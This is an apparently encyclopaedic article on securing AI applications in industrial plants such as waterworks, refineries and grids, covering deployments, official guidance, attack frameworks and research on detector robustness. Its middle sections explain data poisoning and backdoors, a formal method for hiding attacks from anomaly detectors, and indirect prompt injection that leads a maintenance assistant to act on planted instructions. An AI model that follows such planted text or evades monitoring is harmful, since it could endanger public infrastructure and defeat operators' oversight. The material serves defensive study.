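# Cybersecurity of AI Applications in Industrial Operations, and Independent Review Before Deployment

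## Where AI is used in industrial operations and what it may do there

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. They open valves in a waterworks, switch breakers on a power grid and hold the temperature steady in a chemical plant. Information technology (IT) handles the same company's office work, such as email, accounts and documents. Many operators of factories, grids and refineries now add software with a learned model to their OT. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data, whereas older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote. The software is an industrial AI application if its output informs or changes an industrial process. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) lists the main purposes as predictive maintenance,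 process optimisation, quality inspection, energy management and cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity of these applications covers how an attacker could make them give wrong outputs, which features of the software or the plant would prevent or contain that, and who should check those features before the plant relies on them. The harm an attacker could cause depends largely on what the application can do. Wrong outputs from a program that prints a weekly list of worn bearings can mislead a maintenance crew, while wrong outputs from one that sets the chlorine dose can affect a city's drinking water.

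### One plant, from the sensors to the office

The Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant in South Korea has most parts of OT and several kinds of AI. Its owner, the public water company K-water, has run it with AI since 2022. The plant turns raw water into drinking water through eight processes, including chemical dosing, sedimentation, filtration and ozone treatment.

Sensors measure flow, acidity, temperature and turbidity (how cloudy the water is). In a typical plant, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares each reading with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to a pump, valve or motor. The effect shows up in the next reading. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this circuit as a control loop, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

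Operators watch the process and change set points on screens. Behind the screens, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from scattered equipment into one control room. Refineries and chemical plants more often use a distributed control system (DCS), which coordinates the many controllers at a single site. A database called the historian stores the plant's past sensor readings and events. Managers and accountants work on the business network, which many modern plants link to the control system so that the office can see production figures.

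One use of AI in water treatment is dosing coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink. Operators used to run a laboratory test, consult a reference table and set the dose by hand, and they could take more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the river. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes software that replaces this process. It sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as heavy rainfall or excessive algae, applies a model suited to that type, predicts the right dose and sends it directly to the dosing equipment. The models are built from one to three years of plant data, and the system makes a new prediction every one to five minutes.

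Other AI functions at Hwaseong have less control over the plant. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes an energy system that suggests operating plans, and a maintenance system that analyses the vibration of pump motors, raises an alarm and proposes a cause such as a misaligned shaft. Because the control given to AI varies even within one site, it has to be assessed function by function.

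The system is well past the pilot stage, with 43 K-water plants using it by Shin's count. Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reports that the city of Daejeon began full operation of a similar system in May 2025. The size of the benefit is less clear. K-water reports a reduction of more than 4% in chemical costs, while *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, published by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, gives a 14% reduction in chemical use. Cost and quantity are different measures, but the gap is wide enough that a board should ask how the figures were calculated before weighing them against a security risk.

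### The levels of the Purdue model, and the agencies' guidance

Engineers commonly draw a plant as a stack of levels, called the Purdue model, with the machinery at the bottom and head office at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most useful official account of where AI fits into this model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published it on 3 December 2025, with seven other agencies as co-authors: the US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

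The guidance has four principles. Owners of critical infrastructure should understand AI and its particular risks; consider whether AI suits the task, given its effects on OT data and dependence on vendors; establish governance and testing; and build protective practices into the systems themselves. The agencies call these "safety and security practices" in the introduction and "oversight and failsafe practices" in the chapter heading. The difference is small, but anyone who cites the last principle in a contract should say which wording they mean.

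None of it is binding. The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and that all actions under it are voluntary. Its weight comes from the nine signatures and from a shared vocabulary. (BP, the oil company, contributed to the text, and so did five companies that sell network or security products: Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks.)

The table follows the agencies' version of the Purdue model, with one AI use at each level.

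| Level | What sits there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Sensor readings supply the data from which a model learns |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | A small, pre-trained model in the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | A model warns operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
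| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, production management software | A model predicts from historian data when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | A language model or agent speeds up paperwork and planning |

AI products are available for both equipment control and office work. In February 2023 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, began to sell a learned-control service for edge controllers, which are small computers that sit close to the equipment. *An AI series* (2026), from the American Water Works Association (AWWA), reports that nearly 70% of employees at the utility DC Water use AI tools, including agents, for repetitive administrative work. One agent tracks whom the personnel department has contacted.

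According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially using data exported from the plant. That division may not last. Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025) reports that K-water and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to develop language models for the water sector together with frameworks for autonomous plant operation. The agreement was a plan, not a working system, but it brings together language models and plant control, which most plants still keep separate.

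### Predictive models, language models and agents

A predictive model takes in measurements and outputs a number (a dose or a remaining lifetime) or a label ("normal" or "abnormal"). The models at Hwaseong are predictive, and many are fairly simple by current standards, such as collections of decision trees.

A large language model takes in text, and often images, and generates text in response. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The model can also produce plausible but false statements. For these reasons, CISA and ASD's ACSC judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

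An agent is software that processes data, makes a decision and starts an action on its own. Industrial agents do not always contain a language model. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents directly control the removal of acid gas at oil company Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa first trained them on a simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually favours the actions that score well. It reported 10% to 15% less use of steam and of amine (the liquid that absorbs the gas), and about 5% less use of electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

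The distinction matters for security because it affects which attacks are possible. Prompt injection works only on a model that reads text, since the attacker places text in a language model's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions. A controller that reads only temperatures and levels is instead vulnerable to false readings. Buyers cannot determine which risk applies from the word "agent" in a sales brochure.

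### Three levels of authority

How far an application may act is a separate matter from what kind of model it contains. An application can advise, it can act after human approval, or it can control equipment directly. (The agencies draw a coarser line, between "passive" AI that recommends and "active" AI that directly influences control.)

Honeywell (2025) describes a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery. The application forecasts trouble for control room operators, who remain free to ignore its advice. According to preliminary results in BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Twelve minutes is a useful head start for someone running a refinery unit, but five events is a small number, and the tool's value also depends on how often it gives false warnings.

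The best documented case for the two higher levels is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, because it has been through both. The chemical company ENEOS Materials uses the column to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Two valves must keep the liquid level steady while the column takes as much heat as possible from waste heat. Conventional automation had not achieved this, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the column, and engineers checked its behaviour against plant data and their own knowledge.

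The next stage was action after approval. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators spent six months reviewing the valve settings the model recommended and typing the ones they accepted into the DCS. ENEOS then let the model move the valves itself, which it did for 35 days without a break in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) reported that over a year-long run the controller coped with outdoor temperature swings of about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said it had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems. The model works within fixed limits, the plant's ordinary alarms and automatic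 cut-outs stay active, and operators can switch it off.

This is good evidence that direct control by a learned model is an established practice in at least one chemical plant. It is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because all of these accounts come from the supplier, from its customer at the supplier's conference, or from coverage that the supplier sponsored. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that during the 35 days several operators telephoned to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who have grown used to surprising but harmless valve movements may find it harder to spot one caused by an attacker.

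The same staff say that if something goes wrong they can stop the AI "and go back to normal DCS operation". For this column, normal operation meant that a person had to operate the valves every 15 minutes. The fallback therefore depends on how well operators can still do a job they have mostly not done since 2022. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn in general terms about this loss of manual skill.

Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after the plant made modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but it later reported that a new version started up in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both accounts can be true, since the shutdowns may be different, or the old model may still have been fit for use when the new one replaced it. Still, someone reviewing the security of the column would need to know exactly which model was running, and when.

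### Why the security of a plant differs from that of an office

NIST explains why a plant often cannot disconnect its computers, reboot them and install the latest updates overnight, as an office that suspects a break-in can. The plant's software acts on the physical world, so a mistake can injure people, release chemicals or wreck equipment. Many processes run continuously, and operators must plan a stop days or weeks ahead. A delay that nobody would notice in an email system may also be unacceptable in a control loop.

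The equipment is also old. Office computers last three to five years, OT components commonly 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Some run operating systems for which the vendor no longer issues patches, and some lack the memory for encryption or even password protection. Where a patch does exist, both the vendor and the plant have to test it thoroughly before anyone installs it, and service often comes from a single supplier who may withdraw support if the plant adds outside security software. (NIST began to revise its guide with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), but these constraints come from the equipment and will not change with the edition.)

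A learned model can lose accuracy as the process around it changes, which engineers call drift, so it may need retraining far more often than the plant replaces a controller. Each retraining is a software change in a plant where changes are supposed to be rare and well tested. Operators may be tempted to put off retraining for too long, or to let the supplier update the model through a permanent remote connection, which gives an intruder another way in.

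Engineers and computer specialists use the words "safety" and "security" differently. Here, functional safety means protecting people and equipment from physical harm, whatever the cause. Security means protecting information and systems from people who would read, alter or disable them without permission. An attacker who raises a chemical dose has breached security and created a safety problem. The two can also conflict. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office but could be dangerous at a control screen in an emergency. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

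Evidence that an AI controller is safe does not show that it is secure against attack. The results that ENEOS and Yokogawa report cover weather, feedstock and maintenance shutdowns, but not attempts to deceive the controller. A person who falsifies the level reading can choose the value and timing that would do the most damage, and a year of good performance through summer and winter gives little assurance against that.

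In an attack on AI, someone manipulates an application's data, model or surrounding software so that its output is wrong. This differs from an attack made with AI, in which someone uses an AI tool to break into a system that may contain no AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC deal mainly with the weaknesses of AI that a plant has installed, though they also expect AI-enabled attacks on IT and OT to increase. A plant has to prepare for intruders who use AI even if it has no learned models, and installing one gives them a new target. The two kinds of attack can also be combined. For example, an intruder might use a language model to find a way into the historian, then alter the records from which the maintenance model learns.

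## How an industrial AI application can be attacked

An attacker can interfere with a learned model at any stage from its first training data to its latest update. The access needed, the possible damage and the chance of detection differ by stage. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies and sorts attacks on industrial AI by when the attacker intervenes. Poisoning happens before deployment and evasion happens afterwards. In extraction, an attacker repeatedly queries a working model to learn how it produces its outputs.

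An imaginary waterworks illustrates the stages. It has a predictive model that sets the coagulant dose, an anomaly detector that monitors sensor readings for signs of an attack, and a large language model assistant that uses the plant's manuals to answer maintenance questions.

### From the training data to the latest update

Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly. To poison the dosing model, someone would have to change records in the historian or in the files that engineers export from it. Careless poisoning makes the model worse overall, and engineers would probably notice when they tested it. A backdoor is harder to find, because the false records teach the model to go wrong only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that a backdoored model can pass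 its tests if the test data do not contain the trigger. But Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, that a backdoor attack normally requires control of both the training data and the later live inputs.

An attacker can also poison the alarm without tampering with the model's predictions. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites one study in which researchers corrupted the process that learns an alarm threshold, and another in which researchers altered archived electricity demand records before they were used to train a grid detector. Such work is fairly rare. Most research on attacks against industrial detectors has dealt with evasion, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026).

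To alter a trained model file, an attacker must reach the server that stores it or the supplier that made it. They can then change the model's behaviour without tampering with the data, and may be able to hide ordinary malware in the file. Plant staff would notice a local change if they compared the file with a known good copy, but the comparison would not help if the supplier's copy was already corrupt. Several companies that use the same model could then have the same fault.

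An industrial AI application also includes ordinary software around the model, such as code libraries, database connections and an operating system. An attack on this software may require no knowledge of machine learning. For example, someone who controls the historian server can change the readings just before the detector receives them. The signs are the same as for any other intrusion, such as odd log entries and unfamiliar programs, and are useful only if someone checks for them.

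Once the application is running, an attacker can alter the model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output, which is called evasion. At the waterworks, the attacker would need control of some readings on their way from the PLCs to the model, and many old controllers cannot check who sent a message. A dosing model that receives falsely low turbidity readings adds too little coagulant. An anomaly detector that receives normal-looking readings raises no alarm while something else damages the pumps. The operators' screens may display the same false values, so the first sign of trouble could be cloudy water in a laboratory sample.

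The assistant reads text, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. In an indirect injection, an attacker without an account on the assistant can plant instructions in a manual, a maintenance ticket or a supplier's notice. The assistant reads them when an employee asks a question that leads it to that document. The employee sees a fluent answer but not the planted instructions.

An attacker could also use the assistant to issue work orders or change set points if it has permission to do so. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, warns in its catalogue of attacks on AI that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. The plant's logs would show a valid command from an authorised account, and staff could trace it to the planted text only if the logs also recorded what the assistant had read.

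Each update exposes the application again to attacks at every earlier stage. An attacker who controls the supplier's update channel, or the data for the next retraining, can corrupt a model that was sound when the plant accepted it. An intruder can also use poisoned data or altered models to keep a foothold after the plant restarts its computers and changes its passwords. Staff might notice that the application behaves differently after an update but not suspect an attack, because they expect updates to change its behaviour.

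### Stolen process data and false alarms

Theft of process data means copying the readings, set points, diagrams or models that describe how a plant works. An attacker needs only read access, and because the theft doesn't disturb the process, operators would see nothing unusual on their screens. Employees may also give such data away by pasting it into a public chatbot. Thapa and colleagues include this under "shadow AI", the unapproved or undocumented use of AI at work. Some information is already public. MITRE lists journals, conference papers and company blogs among the places where attackers can learn how a victim uses AI, and suppliers' success stories may also reveal this.

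The data are valuable to attackers, who can use them to prepare an attack. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends stronger protection for the historian because attackers could train models on its contents and use them to generate convincing false readings. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that gathering operational data in one place for AI can help an attacker plan a more targeted physical effect. Some attackers appear interested in this kind of knowledge. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, has observed several groups mapping control loops inside plants they had entered.

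An attacker can overload operators with false alarms until they stop taking alerts seriously, then carry out the real attack. To do this, the attacker must control some of the detector's inputs. Operators would notice the alarms immediately, but they might blame a badly tuned model. Even if no other attack follows, false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

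Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, defined evasion in a plant mathematically. They attacked a detector that learns to compress and rebuild a set of sensor readings. It rebuilds familiar combinations accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong.

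Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the readings of $n$ sensors at one moment, and $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$ the detector's rebuilt values. The alarm score is the average squared difference:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

The detector raises an alarm when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. During an attack on the pumps, the true readings would score above $\tau$. To hide this, the attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each reading they control. With the physical condition written out separately, their problem is:

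$$\min_{\delta}\; s(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \notin K, \quad x+\delta \in P$$

Here $K$ is the set of sensors the attacker controls, and $P$ is the set of readings that could occur together in the real plant. The attack succeeds if the new score is no higher than $\tau$. The attacker must also find the changes quickly enough to insert them before the detector receives the readings.

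A water tank illustrates the condition $P$. If the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, and 60 cubic metres of water flow in each hour while 50 flow out, the level must rise by 10 centimetres an hour. If an attacker freezes the level reading to hide the rise, the readings become physically inconsistent, because the flow meters still show more water entering than leaving. The attacker would also have to falsify a reading from one of the flow meters, which may report to a different PLC.

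An attacker can learn which readings normally go together by watching the traffic for a while, as in the work of Erba and colleagues, without knowing the plant's equations. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes one way to extract such a relationship from data, by finding a weighted sum of the readings that stays close to zero in normal operation and moves away from zero when something is wrong. The attacker then searches only among changes that keep the sum near zero.

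An attack on predictive maintenance aims to cause a wrong forecast. *ConfGuard* (2026) models an attacker who looks for the input change $\delta$ that most alters the model's output, measured by $|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|$, while keeping the monitor's score below its alarm threshold. The paper proves an upper limit on the change in output, and this limit rises with the threshold. A plant that raises the threshold to avoid nuisance alarms therefore gives a careful attacker more room to distort the forecast undetected.

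### Why a plant is harder to deceive than an image classifier

Much of the early research on evasion concerned images. An attacker who has the image file can change any pixel almost freely and still have a valid picture, and mainly has to keep the changes too small for a person to see. Sensor readings are more constrained, because they have to obey conservation of mass and energy and each has to follow plausibly from the one before. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which methods from image research produced inputs that could not exist when applied to computer security data, which also has to follow strict rules.

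The effect of physical consistency is clearest in a replay attack, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back during the real attack. Erba and colleagues found that replay increased the number of alarms when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the detector's inputs, because the replayed readings no longer matched the ones the attacker didn't control.

The attacker also gets few chances to practise, since any failed attempt in a plant may set off the alarm. By contrast, someone who knows nothing about an image model can submit one altered picture after another and learn from the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts. Stealing a copy of the plant's model or historian removes much of the difficulty, because the attacker can then experiment elsewhere.

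A plant is easier to deceive in one respect, because nobody compares a sensor reading with an original, so the attacker's change does not have to be small. Erba and colleagues limit the number of sensors the attacker may alter, but not the size of the change. A large false reading can go undetected if the other readings are consistent with it.

Physical consistency also protects a plant only if something checks it, and the checks can miss attacks. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes a detector that used rules about how sensors relate to one another but missed almost all inconsistent readings once the attacker controlled 4 of 43 sensors. In an audit cited by *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), rules learned from past data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks on SWaT, a small research water treatment plant in Singapore. Such rules cannot cover a part of the process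 that has no meter. Range checks on single sensors are weaker still. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), an attack on a simulation model of nuclear plant cooling kept every false value within the normal operating range and altered at most 10 of 102 inputs.

Some attacks avoid the consistency condition. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) presents one that leaves all the values correct and changes only the arrival times of the network data. An attacker who wants false alarms does not need consistent values either, because impossible readings are a good way to trigger them. The condition therefore makes attacks harder to conceal but gives less protection against disruption.

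### Five risk mechanisms and a grid operator's assistant

The formula describes one model and one attacker. It leaves out what people and other systems do with the wrong output, which is the main concern of Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They reviewed 226 sources on large general-purpose AI, such as language models and agents, in critical infrastructure, and identified five mechanisms that shape the risk:

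- Capability emergence: AI gives attackers, and to some extent defenders, new abilities and more speed.
- Infiltration pathways: compromise enters through data, models, suppliers or unapproved tools before the application is in use.
- Cross-system propagation: a failure spreads through shared models, data and automated decisions.
- Control authority: people nominally in charge lose the practical ability to intervene.
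- Response capacity: the organisation lacks the staff, tools or procedures to detect, contain and recover from the failure.

In one invented example, a company that runs a high-voltage grid buys an AI assistant to help sort incidents, plan maintenance and support operators' decisions. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' advisories and internal procedures. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, or a model update, before it reaches the assistant. Later, when the grid is under stress, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe.

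The operator, who is tired of alarms, short of time and missing some of the facts, may accept the AI application's recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. The resulting action may change protection settings or planning assumptions and put more load on neighbouring systems, even if no single component fails. Meanwhile, other tools reuse the same wrong information, and the company and its supplier are unsure who should deal with the problem.

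The assistant in this scenario has the lowest authority level and never operates a switch. A person makes the decision, yet the attack still reaches the grid. Human approval is a weak barrier if the operator has neither an independent source of information nor time to consult one. Each step is plausible, but the case is a thought experiment. The evidence for the five mechanisms is uneven. Thapa and colleagues assigned 157 sources to capability emergence and only 23 to cross-system propagation, for which they describe the empirical evidence as sparse.

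### The NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

Two older frameworks sort attacks in more detail. The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy separates predictive from generative AI, then classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI, the goals are to make the system unavailable, make its outputs wrong or extract private information. The six capabilities are control of training data, training labels, the model, live inputs or source code, and the ability to query the model. These capabilities are a convenient checklist for a plant because each corresponds to something an engineer can lock down or monitor.

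Each attack also has a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, which makes it easy to cite in a contract. A buyer should check the numbers before citing them, because in June 2025 NIST acknowledged an error on the page where the index of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) begins. The notice is on the publication's web page.

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) describes attacks by following an intruder's campaign. Release 2026.07 lists techniques under 16 tactics, or intermediate aims, from reconnaissance to impact. ATLAS changes much faster than the NIST document. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that releases are now monthly and that one project helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with particular attention to language models and agents. Most of the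 16 organisations thanked in the paper are banks, consultancies, and technology or security companies. They include Siemens but no water, power or oil company.

The table applies the three frameworks to the grid scenario.

| Event | NIST taxonomy | ATLAS tactic | Risk mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses AI to write a convincing false procedure | Misuse violation, if they had to bypass a model's safeguards | Resource Development | Capability emergence |
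| The false procedure enters a source that the assistant reads | Indirect prompt injection or data poisoning | Initial Access or AI Attack Staging | Infiltration pathways |
| A hurried operator accepts the recommendation | Integrity violation, which covers only the assistant's output | Impact | Control authority |
| Other tools reuse the wrong information | No separate category | Impact | Cross-system propagation |
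| Company and supplier lose time over who should respond | No category | No tactic | Response capacity |

Thapa and colleagues argue that lists of attack types cannot explain how such an event grows into a failure of the whole system, and the last three rows support their argument. But their categories, such as "infiltration pathways", are too broad for a technical test. An engineer needs a more specific term, such as "indirect prompt injection", to know what to try. Independent reviewers could use the NIST taxonomy or ATLAS to choose tests, and the five mechanisms to choose questions for operators and managers.

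None of the three covers the machinery in detail. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computer platforms to conventional cybersecurity. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers PLCs and field equipment in a separate section on industrial control systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), that section has 12 tactics and 78 techniques, and the October release added campaigns against US water utilities. A reviewer tracing an attack from a poisoned document to an open valve will need both catalogues.

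### From possible routes to actual risk

This kind of threat analysis can establish that a route exists and what access it requires. For example, a company can use it to find out, before buying an assistant, that the assistant would read documents that outsiders can edit. The analysis does not establish how often attackers take such a route. Thapa and colleagues caution that their source counts measure how much people have written about a mechanism, not how often it causes incidents.

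ATLAS labels each technique according to the evidence for it, using three labels introduced in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" techniques have worked in exercises on realistic systems, and "realized" techniques have been used in actual incidents. Even the "realized" label shows only that a technique has been used somewhere, perhaps against an office or a bank, not how often it is used against waterworks.

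Real attackers may also prefer cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. They identified 100 as attempts at evasion, in which the attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping and blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. The constrained formula is therefore best read as describing a capable opponent. A plant that tests only against that opponent could miss cruder attacks, such as unplugging a sensor.

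The available counts of industrial cyberattacks are small and do not separate out those on AI. TechTarget cites a count by Waterfall Security Solutions, another security vendor, of 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, but this does not show how many, if any, exploited a learned model. The frameworks also do not estimate how much harm an attack would do. The NIST taxonomy explicitly makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. The same false turbidity reading might waste some coagulant at one waterworks and force another to shut off a city's supply, depending on how much treated water each has in reserve.

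## Experiments on AI that reads sensor data

Researchers measure how badly an attack affects a given model in the laboratory, usually using recorded data and sometimes a small working plant. Most experiments study anomaly detectors, for which good public data exist. Fewer study forecasting models and learned controllers, even though a controller's mistakes directly affect the equipment.

### The SWaT testbed

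Much of the public data comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), the research plant in Singapore mentioned earlier. It produces about five gallons (19 litres) of treated water a minute in six stages. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage, which has a raw water tank with a level sensor, a motorised valve and flow meter on the inlet pipe, and a pump at the outlet. A PLC reads the level and decides when to let water in. If an attacker reports a falsely low level, the PLC keeps filling the tank until it overflows. A falsely high reading makes the PLC stop the inflow, and the pump can then run dry and break.

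For the standard dataset, researchers ran the plant for eleven days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second. They carried out 36 attacks over four of those days and none over the other seven. They designed the attacks by hand, which required thorough knowledge of the process, and some had no effect on the plant. Studies that use this dataset all test against the same 36 attacks, so a good result may not carry over to new attacks.

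A detector learns normal operation from the seven quiet days. Training adjusts the reconstruction detector described in the previous section until it rebuilds those days' readings with little error. Erba and colleagues attacked a detector whose threshold was higher than 99.5% of the training errors. It averaged the error over a short window so that a single odd reading would not trigger an alarm.

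### F1 score and false-negative rate

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 readings, and 120 of them come from an attack. It flags 100 readings, of which 90 really are from the attack. Its precision, the share of flagged readings that are correct, is 90/100 = 0.90. Its recall, the share of attack readings that it catches, is 90/120 = 0.75. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, here 30/120 = 0.25. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

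$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.75}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 0.82$$

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. A detector that flagged all 1,000 readings would have a false-negative rate of zero but an F1 score of 0.21, so it is best to look at both numbers.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is less useful. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained classifiers on normal SWaT records plus 112,480 altered attack records, and reported 95% accuracy on the recordings that include attacks. But 88% of the records in that test are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 88%. The altered records also came from the same 36 attacks as the test, so the result is weak evidence that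 the classifiers would recognise an unfamiliar attack.

### Attack records in the training data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues at Ontario Tech University studied what happens if attack records get into the data from which a detector learns normal operation. Their *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compares 11 detectors on SWaT data, with three kinds of contamination:

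- Random injection: the researchers picked attack records at random and added them to the training data as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection: they added the attack records closest to the average normal reading.
- Feature noise: they added small random errors to some of the normal records.

Contamination was equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data, which held about 277,000 normal records. At 1%, that was roughly 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of plant operation. An engineer who exports data from the historian and gets the start time of an incident wrong could cause this much contamination by accident.

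The researchers repeated every combination three times with different random choices, which gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. The table shows the averages and the largest fall in F1 across the twelve combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE (sequence autoencoder) | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive readings | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 |
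| LOF (local outlier factor) | How isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 |
| ABOD (angle-based outlier detection) | Spread of the angles to nearby records | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 |
| AE (autoencoder) | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| KNN (nearest neighbours) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 |
| SVM (support vector machine) | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 |
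| PCA (principal component analysis) | Departure from the main patterns in which sensors vary together | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 |
| HBOS (histogram-based score) | How rare each sensor's value is, taken separately | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF (cluster-based outlier factor) | Distance to large clusters of records | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 |
| IForest (isolation forest) | How quickly random splits isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 |
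| MCD (minimum covariance determinant) | Distance from a robust estimate of the centre | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 |

LSTM-AE had the best score on clean data, but random injection of 1% halved it, from 0.88 to 0.44. The same injection reduced LOF to 0.40, KNN to 0.34 and ABOD to 0.31. PCA's score never fell by more than 0.045. A buyer who ranks the detectors by their worst result instead of their clean score would put PCA first (0.77), followed by HBOS (0.76) and SVM (0.75), with KNN and ABOD last (0.20).

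These robust detectors also missed many attacks. PCA missed 31% of attack readings even when its training data were clean, and the isolation forest, which lost no performance, missed 42%. But PCA took only 1.5 seconds to train, compared with 140 seconds for LSTM-AE, so a plant could easily run it alongside a more sensitive detector.

At low amounts, similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection, but it badly damaged KNN, LOF and ABOD at 10%. Feature noise had almost no effect, but the researchers tested only one size of noise, and random errors are very different from coordinated false readings on several sensors.

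### Why neighbourhood methods fail

KNN, LOF and ABOD classify a reading by comparing it with the closest training records. KNN trained on a sample of 50,000 records, so 1% contamination put about 500 attack records in the sample, an average of 14 for each of the 36 attacks. The attacks lasted about 25 minutes on average, and readings taken during the same attack resemble each other. When the detector later receives a reading from one of these attacks, five similar records nearby are enough for it to classify the reading as normal.

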